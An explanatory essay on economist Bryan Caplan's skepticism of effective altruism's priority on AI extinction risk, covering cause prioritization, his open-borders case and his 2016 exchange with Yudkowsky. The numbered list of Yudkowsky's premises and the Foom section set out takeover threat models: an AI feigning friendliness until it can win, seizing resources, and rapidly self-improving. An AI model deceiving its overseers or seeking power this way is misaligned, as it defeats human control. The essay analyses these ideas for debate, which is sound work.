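# Bryan Caplan's skepticism of effective altruism's focus on AI existential risk

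## Caplan, effective altruism and the priority in dispute

Bryan Caplan (born 1971) is an American economist who agrees with much of effective altruism but disagrees with many of its members about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many people in it rank human extinction caused by artificial intelligence among the gravest dangers, and some devote their careers to preventing it. Caplan thinks the danger is very small and the attention misplaced. He has argued this since 2016, when he discussed the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has spent decades warning of AI extinction, and he has publicly bet money on his view.

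### A libertarian economist

Caplan is a professor of economics at George Mason University. He blogged for the economics site EconLog from 2005 to 2022, and since March 2022 he has written mainly for Bet On It, a blog he edits that is hosted by the Salem Center for Policy at the University of Texas. Several of his books challenge beliefs that most educated people hold. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* blames bad policy on the voters who ask for it. *The Case Against Education* treats most schooling as a costly way to impress employers, and *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* argues that parents put far too much work into raising their children.

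Caplan is a radical libertarian. The episode page of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Bryan Caplan* lists among his theses that anarcho-capitalism, in which private firms take over everything the state now does, is "the ultimate form of government". He also argues for open borders. In April 2022 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization that grew out of EA and runs a long-form podcast, that immigration is the part of the labor market most worth deregulating. His blog's name reflects his belief that people who make confident claims about the future should be willing to bet on them.

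### How effective altruists compare problems

Carol Sue Snowden worked for thirty years as a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, lived frugally, and left more than a million dollars to the city's library and seven local schools. Rubenstein, in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, uses the bequest to show what is unusual about the movement. Most people would simply admire Snowden, but an effective altruist would say that she was right to give and picked the wrong recipients.

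Figures from the philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, show why. Singer, who helped to launch EA, writes that its donors, guided by charity evaluators such as GiveWell, have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 a life, and at that average Snowden's million would have saved some 240 people. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2025) writes in *Some thoughts on charitable donations* that people who pledge a tenth of their income on EA's advice typically pay for malaria prevention, deworming and childhood vaccination, and that many also give to animal welfare.

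Effective altruists compare whole problems as well as charities. They rank problems by how much good further money or work on them would do, and a problem's place in that ranking is its *cause priority*. The ranking depends on each problem's scale (how much harm it does), tractability (how much of it a given amount of extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it).

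Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, the world spends $50 million a year fighting it, and doubling that spending would prevent a tenth of the deaths. The extra $50 million would save 10,000 lives, at $5,000 each. If the world already spent $500 million, and doubling that would still prevent a tenth of the deaths, each life saved would cost $50,000. The disease is equally deadly in both cases, but it ranks much lower as a priority in the second because it is less neglected.

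Effective altruists compare uncertain projects by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project that is certain to save 100 people has an expected value of 100 lives. A project that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people, and otherwise saves nobody, has an expected value of 1,000 lives. The second project ranks higher, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

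This way of counting gives great weight to *existential risks*, dangers of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an example, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people now alive. *Longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, raises the figure much further, because extinction would also prevent every later generation. If a thousand times as many people are still to come as are alive today, the same one-in-a-million reduction is worth about eight million lives. (A person can care about extinction without being a longtermist. Eight thousand lives is already a lot.)

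### How AI became a main cause

Effective altruism began with charitable giving, not AI risk. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, a disappointed critic's account, traces the movement of the late 2000s and early 2010s to two simple ideas: comfortable people in rich countries should give to the world's poorest, and the best charities are so much better than the worst that choosing well matters as much as giving at all. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) likewise says the founders started from the lack of evidence behind much charitable giving.

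The case for prioritizing AI rested on existential risk. If a future system became far more capable than people and was *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued goals its makers and users did not intend, the loss could be total. In the early 2010s very few people were working to prevent this, so AI scored high on both scale and neglectedness. Tractability was harder to judge, since nobody could run a trial like those used to test whether bed nets work. Plenty of effective altruists were unpersuaded, as the journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot*, whose title gives his present view of the dispute.

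*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), one of the movement's founders, gives the fullest recent account of where the movement is heading. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) He recalls that around 2014 people in the movement discussed the risk of an AI takeover a good deal, but most pursued other careers while they waited for the field to mature. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, has since grown so much that it could absorb the movement. It now has its own institutions, and on university campuses AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups. MacAskill estimates that a technical safety researcher at some employers can start at about a million dollars a year, including equity.

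He lists EA's current causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk (the danger of catastrophic pandemics) and "meta", the work of building the movement. He says that some of his colleagues regard EA as a legacy movement that can be left to fade now that AI safety no longer depends on it, while others want to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

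MacAskill wants neither, and proposes that EA work to make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, as a major focus though far from the only one. This would include work on AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion by AI, the character that companies give their models, the welfare and rights of AI systems, and the governance of space. His illustrative list of sixteen causes still includes global health and factory farming. He suggests that causes outside the established ones should make up perhaps 30% or more of EA's teaching material, about half of its public debate online, and 15% of people's main work, with this last share rising later.

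His reason is that the newer areas together matter at least as much as biorisk and technical AI alignment, while far fewer people work on them. He also finds EA "intellectually adrift", and partly blames a habit of caution and concern for image left over from the collapse of FTX in 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misappropriated customers' money. *The Problem with Effective Altruism* attributes much of the damage to the heavy dependence of EA's core institutions on his donations.

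MacAskill acknowledges that the newer fields do not yet have the organizations to absorb many people. He also sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years, in which case he would reassess.

AI has risen more in EA's priorities than in its funding. The philosopher Walter Veit (2026), in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*, puts existential risks at only 30% of the movement's funding in 2026, and that share includes risks other than AI. The balance could shift, since MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth has grown with the value of AI companies.

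EA has become a political target. The US Department of War posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism". In the same season, Singer notes, *The Economist* put the movement on its cover as "this century's biggest idea". From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to effective altruists.

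### A friendly critic

Caplan's complaint differs from these because he likes the movement and often says so. In *The Good Group*, a January 2022 Econlib post, he named EA clubs as his favorite student groups, ahead of libertarian ones, and reported a good experience with every one he had met. He found their members knowledgeable, curious and hard to shock. He meant it kindly when he estimated that the typical member was 20% philanthropist and 80% armchair intellectual.

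He also shares their method. In that post, he most praised ranking problems by "their severity and remediability", which effective altruists call scale and tractability. From this he concluded that nobody should do "all that we can" about anything, because resources are scarce, some problems fix themselves, and many cures do more harm than the disease. That conclusion bears on everything he has since written about AI. An effective altruist could accept all of this, but a libertarian will tend to find more examples of bad cures, especially where the cure is regulation.

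Caplan reasons the same way about subjects other than AI. In a late 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he and the host, Rob Wiblin, discussed whether people should stop following the news. Caplan granted that harrowing coverage of a disaster raises money for the victims. He then raised what he called "the EA point", asking whether the tragedies that get the most coverage are the ones that should get the most money. He was asking donors to compare the good their money would do in different places and to distrust their reaction to whatever is most vivid.

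In *How Not to Be an Effective Altruist*, Caplan calls himself a big fan of effective altruism but suspects its followers of a related weakness, a tendency to obsess over "bizarre issues primarily because they are intellectually engrossing". His examples are shrimp welfare, the fear that AI will exterminate humanity, and the Doomsday Argument, an attempt to show from probability theory that humanity will end fairly soon. He would rather talk to EA audiences about open borders and housing deregulation.

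Effective altruists also take an interest in Caplan. The *Bryan Caplan* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists more than a dozen posts by or about him, including two September 2026 replies to his latest criticism.

### Three claims about AI

Caplan's skepticism about AI contains three separate claims, and both he and his critics sometimes slide from one to another.

One of Caplan's claims is that AI will not change the world very much soon. In the 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin pressed him on whether machines might take over so much work that people no longer hold back economic growth. Caplan said he did not expect this by 2035, or by 2060. This *slow-change claim* is more about AI's effects than its abilities. He said it "wouldn't shock" him if computers could do the mental work of ten billion smart adults by 2060, but he expected human institutions, including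 the legal system, to slow down the use of that ability. This was his view in 2023, and by September 2026 he was calling AI "such a promising technology".

The *survival claim* is that AI will not cause human extinction, an outcome often called AI doom. Wiblin estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would go very badly in some way over the next 40 years, and a more than 10% chance that it would go extremely well. Caplan replied that his "negative tail risk is very low", meaning that he thought an extremely bad outcome was very unlikely. A very low but nonzero risk can still matter a great deal in an argument about expected value.

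The *priority claim* is that AI risk should not be one of EA's top causes. Caplan made it most sharply in his September 2026 essay *EA: The Good, the Bad, and the Buggy*, which Veit quotes at length. Caplan writes that many effective altruists have "basically lost interest in philanthropy that demonstrably saves many human lives" and started obsessing about AI. He adds that their efforts to curtail AI will probably do more harm than all the good EA did through deworming, malaria prevention and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households.

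Caplan has defended all three claims, but none of them follows from the others. AI could transform the economy within a decade and leave everyone alive, which would make the slow-change claim false and the survival claim true. It could also spread slowly for forty years, much as Caplan expects, and still cause a catastrophe.

The claim that AI risk should not be effective altruism's top priority depends even less on the probability of doom. Someone who put that probability at 10% could accept the claim if they thought that nobody knew how to spend money usefully on the problem, or that enough people already worked on it. Conversely, someone who agreed with Caplan that humanity will almost certainly survive could still rank AI first, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. They could also worry about several dangers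 on MacAskill's list that would leave most people alive, such as an AI-assisted coup.

Two of Caplan's claims are in tension. His claim that the harm from curbing AI would outweigh all of EA's good works depends on AI's benefits being very large. But the larger and nearer those benefits are, the harder it is to defend his claim that AI will not change much soon. He can hold both by saying that the gains will be enormous but will come slowly, though the harm from delaying them then depends on how slowly they would have come.

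## Demonstrable gains against speculative risks

Open borders, the policy of letting anyone take a job in any country, is the cause Caplan most wants effective altruists to take up. He directly contrasted it with preventing catastrophes in *Open Borders as Ultra-Effective Altruism*, a talk he gave to Vanderbilt University's Effective Altruism club in February 2022. In a Bet On It post of the same title, he wrote that effective altruists try to minimize the cost of doing good, and that open borders would do great good "at a cost of less than zero".

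He was used to such audiences. In 2019 he had been a guest on The Turing Test, the podcast of Harvard's EA students. Its premise comes from the "ideological Turing test", a phrase he coined for stating an opponent's view so well that listeners think you hold it. 80,000 Hours has interviewed him at least three times.

### From one migrant to the world economy

In Caplan's example, a Haitian who earns $5 a day at home can easily earn $75 a day in Miami, fifteen times as much with the same skills. Economists call this gap in pay a *place premium*. Caplan attributes it to productivity, since a worker produces far more in a rich country and employers who compete for workers have to pay accordingly. If he is right, the migrant's extra $70 a day comes from extra output rather than from other people's income.

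He next argues that poor people stay where they are almost entirely because of laws. Global surveys find that over a billion people want to leave their countries, and he calls the cost of transport "a rounding error". As evidence that the law stops them, he cites the black-market price of illegal entry and the demand for places in the immigration lottery.

Caplan himself raises the worry that moving might pay off for one migrant but not for a billion. He answers that open borders would roughly double gross world product. The figure comes from a literature that the economist Michael Clemens surveyed in 2011 in *Economics and Emigration*. The EA Forum's *Immigration reform* entry gives the survey's range as gains of 67% to 122% of world GDP, which puts Caplan's doubling a little above the middle. The entry also cites a 2014 post in which the researcher Carl Shulman defended a more modest version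 of the case. Shulman argued that the effect of freer migration on absolute poverty is much more certain than the most extreme estimates of extra output.

The economist George Borjas objected that output can double only if billions of people move. He reasoned that either too few would come to produce the gains, or so many would come so suddenly that they would disrupt the receiving societies. Caplan replies, citing the economist Paul Collier's work on how migrant communities grow, that migration starts slowly and then accelerates, so rich countries would have decades to adjust. Caplan gives Puerto Rico, whose people can move freely to the US mainland, as an example of open borders in practice.

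This is a fair answer to Borjas. But the $75 a day is based on the measured gains of people who moved under today's restrictions, whereas the doubling of the world economy is a model's forecast for several decades after a change in the law that no rich country has tried on this scale.

Caplan grants that immigration may harm native taxpayers, culture, liberty and the environment. He thinks a numerate effective altruist should not worry much about these harms, because a trillion dollars minus a billion is still about a trillion. Where a harm is real, he favors "keyhole solutions", which address it directly while still admitting the migrant, such as an entry fee to compensate taxpayers. His arithmetic works if the harms are about a thousandth of the gains. But if very large inflows damaged the institutions that make rich countries productive, the gains themselves would shrink.

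### The price of changing a law

Caplan promised the Vanderbilt club a "huge demonstrable gain" with "no donation required". He said that ineffective altruists like symbolism and sacrifice, while effective ones like substance and savings. He added that effective altruists like to adjust for probabilities, and that the gains of open borders are demonstrable, unlike "speculation about 'catastrophic risk' avoidance". He closed by challenging his listeners to name any cause that deserved their support more.

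(A cause that requires no sacrifice also suits his ethics. Singer holds that people in rich countries have a duty to give, and Caplan has debated him on it; the EA Forum lists a May 2023 account of the debate under the title *Virtue vs Obligation*. In a February 2022 interview with the Utilitarian Podcast, Caplan observed that even the most scrupulous utilitarians he knows do not give away all their surplus wealth. Since they are clearly not selfish people, he infers that they do not really believe in the duty.)

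One reader responded to the challenge in the comments on the Bet On It post. The reader had seen the post linked at an EA meetup on unconventional causes and had marked open borders "Strongly Agree" until others pointed out that the listed cause was *lobbying* for open borders. The reader wrote that only politics can open a border and that effective altruists cannot quantify what lobbying achieves.

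The missing number is tractability. Opening a border may cost a government nothing, but persuading it to do so takes money and years of work. Nobody has measured how many more Haitians reach Miami for each million dollars that campaigners spend on books, conferences and lobbyists. The number could be zero, or negative if the campaign provokes a backlash.

Caplan's own views on politics give little reason for optimism. In *How Open Borders Will Win, If It Wins*, he asks why open borders have not happened already if they are so good, and he discusses the question under the title of his book on irrational voters, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he said that it is really hard to persuade anyone over thirty of anything important. He hopes to influence "young elites" who have no power yet but will have some later. That is a sensible strategy for a writer, but its results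 would take decades to appear and would be very hard to trace to him.

Elsewhere he gives full weight to tractability. On the podcast he agreed that bad economic policy in poor countries has probably caused more poverty than immigration restrictions have. Growth one and a half percentage points faster for a century would have more than quadrupled those countries' incomes, compared with a doubling from open borders. Better economic policy therefore offers a larger potential gain than open borders, the cause he told Vanderbilt nobody could beat. He does not put it first because improving a poor country's policies is "probably especially hard to do", but an effective altruist could say the same of open borders.

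Advocacy can work, and EA money has funded it for one of Caplan's two favorite causes, housing deregulation. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with being the first big funder of YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") groups, which campaign to legalize more housing. The EA funder now called Coefficient Giving says its grantees led the way on a New York City zoning reform and a California law that will together allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. Open borders, Caplan's other favorite cause, has no comparable win that donors could use to estimate the value of the next grant.

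### A worked comparison

Gus Docker, the host of the Utilitarian Podcast, asked Caplan whether a million dollars should go to malaria nets or to better policy. Caplan said that if you want to be confident you are doing some good, "it's gotta be malaria nets". But he thought the best use of the money was probably to hire experts in international law to look for countries with loopholes in their immigration rules. He said that if the million got even a hundred people from poor countries into rich ones, it would very likely do more good than the nets.

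That judgment is bold, because at Singer's average of about $4,100 a life, the nets would save some 240 people, and each migrant's move would have to be worth more than two lives. Caplan's case rests partly on the money that migrants send home. A migrant who earned $75 a day for 250 days a year and sent back a tenth of it would send almost $1,900 a year, reaching $10,000, the price of the move, in a little over five years. Migrants' families would mostly not spend this money on malaria nets, so it doesn't settle which option does more good. But Caplan was willing to pass over the surest option for an uncertain one that he expected to do more good, and effective altruists who work on AI reason in the same way.

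Both kinds of uncertain project can be compared by their cost per expected life saved. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any study, that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 expected lives, at $12,500 each.

Now suppose that $1 billion spent on immigration advocacy has a 1-in-100 chance of persuading rich countries to admit 80 million more workers. The expected number of extra migrants is 800,000. If lifting ten people out of poverty for good is worth as much as saving one life, the campaign's expected benefit equals saving 80,000 lives, also at $12,500 each.

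| Illustrative assumption | Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion | Chance that a $1 billion immigration campaign succeeds | Cost per life, or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $1,250 |
| Middle | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | $12,500 |
| Pessimistic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $125,000 |

Both causes beat a charity that saves a life for $4,100 under the optimistic assumptions, but lose to it under the other two sets. The migrant's gain in pay, the well-measured part of Caplan's case, determines only how many migrants' moves are worth as much as saving one life. The result depends far more on the campaign's chance of success, which is a guess, as is the cut in extinction risk.

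Open borders does have one advantage over AI safety: a campaigner can see whether a country issues more visas, drop what fails, and get part of the benefit from a partial success. Nobody will observe a fall in the probability of extinction from 100 in 100,000 to 99 in 100,000. Someone who works on AI safety can check intermediate results, such as whether a new method catches a model that deceives its users, but still has to argue that these results make humanity more likely to survive.

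### Catastrophic risk without the far future

Caplan's word "speculation" best fits the longtermist argument, because it counts generations who may never exist. Shulman, who defended freer migration in 2014, has also made a case that doesn't depend on those generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), he and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution rules, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

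In the table's illustrative example, a $1 billion program cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, which would save 3,400 expected lives among about 340 million Americans. US agencies value each life they expect a rule to save at roughly $10 million, so the benefit would be worth $34 billion. Even counting only Americans alive today, the program would break even if it cut the risk by just 1 in 3.4 million.

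I think this refutes the idea that only people with unusual views about the future could want to spend money on such risks, but it doesn't give effective altruists a reason to put AI first. A government that values a life at $10 million should fund many things that a donor who can save a life for a few thousand dollars should not. In the middle row of the table, AI safety is an excellent use of US Treasury money but only about a third as cost-effective as malaria nets.

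Caplan can also avoid this conclusion by disputing the size of the risk. Spending cannot reduce a risk by more than its full size, so if he believes the chance of AI doom is one in ten million, he has to reject the 1-in-100,000 reduction before anyone multiplies it by eight billion.

### What a taste for proven causes missed

Caplan published his essay in September 2026. The EA Forum user Lovkush posted *Contra Bryan Caplan on effective altruism* the same day, and Veit replied the next day. Caplan's charge that effective altruism has lost interest in proven causes is overstated. As Olvera points out, the charities that GiveWell recommends still hand out malaria nets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A, and pay families to have their babies vaccinated.

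Dylan Matthews once made much the same complaint as Caplan. In 2015 Matthews went to his first EA Global, the movement's main conference, thinking of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". He found that most of the conversations were about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good for the poor. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

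He traces the mistake to two habits. The first was trusting mainstream institutions. He thought that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock, but those institutions turned out to be poor forecasters, or not very interested in forecasting. The second was a "grumpy empiricist" distaste for any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them.

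Some of the people he met in 2015 went to work on the problem. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. A cause is easiest to influence when few people work on it, but the evidence is usually thin then, so a donor who waits for demonstrable gains will tend to miss that stage.

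Matthews's change of mind weakens Caplan's claim that change will be slow more than his claim that humanity will survive. The people Matthews now trusts were right that AI would improve fast and matter enormously, but they disagree about how dangerous it is, and he does not claim that events have shown it will kill anyone. Having influence over AI is also not the same as reducing the risk, since several of those early careers led to a company that builds the most capable systems. Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. A donor who had funded every small group with a dramatic forecast would have wasted a lot of money.

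### A speculative risk that Caplan takes seriously

Caplan has made long-range forecasts himself. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

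He used the idea again when Docker asked whether the world needs a single government to protect it from engineered pandemics and unsafe AI. Caplan replied that creating one would take a world war and would remove the rival countries that have always limited tyrannies by overtaking them and showing their subjects a better life. A tyranny without such rivals, he said, might last for tens of thousands of years. This argument about a small chance of permanent damage to humanity's future has the same form as the longtermist case for working on AI.

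Caplan can defend treating totalitarianism and AI differently. Totalitarian states have existed, and North Korea still does, whereas no AI has ever wiped out a species. His remedy also requires very little, since he asks only that nobody build a world government. But no totalitarian state has ever ruled the world or lasted a thousand years, and his 5% estimate of that risk is the kind of informed guess he discourages others from making.

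Caplan compared AI risk with nuclear war as well as poverty. He told Docker that worrying about AI or engineered pandemics is "a strange allocation of mental resources" while nuclear missiles could already be on their way. A full nuclear war has never happened either, though. He suspected that effective altruists had grown bored with a danger they could do little about and had moved on to newer ones for their "entertainment value". But under cause prioritization, effective altruists are supposed to move from intractable problems to ones with better prospects. Caplan also cited interest in explaining his own choice of cause: his first answer was that big ideas are "more interesting to me" when Docker asked why he campaigns for open borders instead of some modest reform.

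Caplan argued that an engineered germ would kill the people who released it, and that a country that protected its own population first would invite nuclear retaliation. This is a reason to doubt that a government would launch such an attack on purpose, but it doesn't rule out an accident or an attack by a group that wants everyone dead.

Caplan also told Docker that a prediction market showing a 10% chance of very serious AI risk "would be enough to change my mind a lot", though fees and taxes make him trust such markets less than he otherwise would. So he has no rule against acting on dangers that nobody can demonstrate. He gives AI risk low priority because he thinks its probability is tiny.

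## Which steps of the AI-catastrophe argument he rejects

Caplan explained in March 2016 why he thinks the probability is so small. He had challenged pessimists to say why one imagined disaster frightened them more than all the others. Yudkowsky replied with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan reprinted the reply in full under the title *So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition* and answered it point by point on EconLog. ("Unfriendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for misaligned AI.)

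### Four statements and four answers

In plainer words than Yudkowsky's, the statements are these:

1. *Orthogonality.* Intelligence can serve any goal. A machine clever enough to run a factory could use its cleverness to cure diseases or to pile up paperclips, and getting cleverer would not make it kinder.
2. *Instrumental convergence.* Very different goals give an AI reason to seek the same things, such as resources, control and greater ability. An AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would not hate people, but it could use their atoms. It would also pretend to be friendly until it was almost certain to win.
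3. *Rapid or large gains.* AI may improve very fast, or end up far more capable than people, or both.
4. *The conclusion.* The first three together make misaligned AI a critical problem, because AI will do harm by default and will have ways to become powerful.

On the first statement, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest too full of jargon to judge and assumed it meant roughly the same thing. But Yudkowsky was also denying moral internalism, the view that anyone who really understands that an act is wrong will feel some motive not to do it. If that view were true, an AI clever enough to understand ethics might want to behave well without being trained to. Caplan never relies on this possibility, so his failure to address internalism matters little.

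He answered the second statement with one word, "Agree". He disagreed with the third "at least in spirit" and with the fourth outright.

One EconLog commenter, mjgeddes, gave each of the four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about a 6% chance of disaster, and concluded that there was "probably" nothing to worry about. But a 6% chance of losing eight billion people is about 500 million expected deaths, so mild doubt about every step still leaves a very large risk. If Caplan puts the chance of AI doom at one in ten million and fully accepts the first two statements, he has to give the other two a chance of about 1 in 3,000 each, or be almost certain that one of them is false.

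### The Foom debate

Caplan's main reason for rejecting the third statement was that "Robin Hanson wins his 'Foom' debate with Eliezer". Hanson, an economist and Caplan's colleague at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. "Foom" imitates the sound of something shooting upward.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do AI research could improve its own design. The improved version would be better at research, so it would find the next improvement sooner, and so on. One project's AI might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, before anyone else could catch up or intervene.

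Hanson replied that intelligence depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single insight supplies them all. Thousands of people and firms develop, trade and copy these pieces. A project that found one improvement would gain a small lead but still depend on the rest of the economy for nearly everything else. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world.

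Hanson remains a skeptic. In his 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he grants that some concerns are valid but opposes a moratorium on AI and compares the fear of AI to people's long-standing suspicion of outsiders.

Even if Hanson won, that isn't enough to support Caplan's view, because Hanson expected the next great change in growth to make the world economy double every few weeks or months, while Caplan predicts slow change. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

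Yudkowsky's third statement also goes beyond Foom to include large differences in capability that build up gradually. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote as a restatement of the argument, relies more on this part. It argues that nothing stops AI at the human level. Its example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is an easy case, because a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won. But a slow climb to far beyond human ability would still satisfy the third statement, and Hanson's argument against sudden takeover by one project does not rule out such a climb.

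Caplan also objected that anything at all is "possible", so he wanted a probability and a date. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter, but said that nobody knows the timing well. When he tried to infer a forecast from his own plans, he got 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056.

Yudkowsky offered one test. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI passed for human in an hour-long conversation that probed every ability a person has.

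### Fast progress without a sudden takeoff

In 2016, Caplan supported his doubts by writing that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. In April 2026, Caplan wrote on *Bet On It* that AI had developed "much faster than most people expected" since 2017.

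The best measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated the plot with tasks that take people far longer and found some abilities still improving exponentially.

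Progress is weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An examiner could ask a model to do that in an hour's conversation, so the two years in Yudkowsky's test have probably not begun.

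METR's other finding bears more directly on Foom because it concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop that Yudkowsky described). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the speed-up probably came from AI's contribution, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz, who fears an AI catastrophe, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

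The evidence is hard to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

A steady doubling time of four months means eightfold growth a year. At that rate, a model with a ten-hour horizon would be followed a year later by one with an 80-hour horizon, or two working weeks. In a takeoff, the doubling time would itself keep shrinking. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months unless some physical limit stopped them.

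METR has measured fast growth and some acceleration, which is much less than this. Several companies are still competing at the frontier, as Hanson would expect. But in 2016 Caplan saw "no reason to believe" that either a rapid or a large gain was plausible, and the fact that AI already speeds up AI research is such a reason.

### Dangerously un-nice AI

Caplan's answer to the fourth statement depends less on the pace of progress. He wrote that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow only if the first statement were changed to something like "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".

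He found this new premise plausible, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". Such AIs frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He even thought a larger role for AI might make the world a little safer, given the part human error and passion have played in nuclear politics.

Caplan is right that an AI is not dangerous merely because nothing guarantees it will be nice. Most strangers are not guaranteed to be nice either, and people pass them in the street every day. But people have reasons to behave well that an AI may lack. Another commenter, Swami, pointed out that humans are usually nice to others in their group because they depend on one another, and that a very capable AI might not depend on people.

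The comparison with governments has a similar weakness. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire and police who will make arrests, and some have fallen because their soldiers refused. A government with obedient machines would not run that risk. Caplan should find this alarming, since his 2008 chapter put the chance of a thousand-year world tyranny at 5%.

Yudkowsky tried to find out exactly why the revised premise didn't worry Caplan, and gave him three possible reasons to choose from:

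- A paperclip-maximizing AI would not be dangerous even if it were smarter than people.
- Such an AI would not be dangerous at around human intelligence, and AIs like it will not become much smarter than that.
- Such AIs are improbable unless governments make them on purpose.

Caplan never replied in the thread, but his post had already pointed to the last of these reasons. His later writing also fits it, since he expects developers to get the AI they intend.

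A commenter called John objected to this within hours. If instrumental convergence is true, he wrote, dangerously un-nice AI seems easy to make by accident, so no malevolent government is needed. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, would be dangerous even if nobody intended it. Caplan didn't answer John either.

Caplan could have replied that instrumental convergence describes what an AI would do if it single-mindedly maximized something, not how often people will build such an AI. An AI that books a flight and then stops has little use for the world's resources. This reply is coherent, but it raises the engineering question of how reliably developers can produce the limited, obedient goals they intend, which Caplan's "Agree" does not settle.

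The commenter roystgnr doubted that they could do it reliably, since every large program ever written has had bugs. He had repaired bugs that corrupted files and whole hard drives, but always by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, and the world has neither a reset switch nor a backup. Most bugs, though, make a program fail, which wouldn't lead to an AI takeover. A bug that left an AI working well toward the wrong goal would be more worrying.

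### What customers want

Caplan argues that AI will obey because its makers want it to. In early 2017, Vox questioned him and 16 other experts for Illing's *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?*. He replied that AI, "like domesticated animals, is designed to serve the interests of the creators", and was therefore no scarier than the people behind it. He worried about AI in North Korean hands the way he worried about North Korean missiles, but called stories of AI turning on mankind "just paranoid".

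The economist Scott Sumner replied on Econlib on March 14, 2017. Sumner was not worried about AI taking over, and accepted for the sake of argument that AI is only as bad as its users. But he argued that even perfectly obedient AI could be a catastrophe, because some users are very bad. The Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs because he thought the Industrial Revolution was a mistake, might have a successor who wanted to save the animals by getting rid of humanity. The threat of retaliation, which can restrain North Korea's government, would not restrain a man willing to die for his cause.

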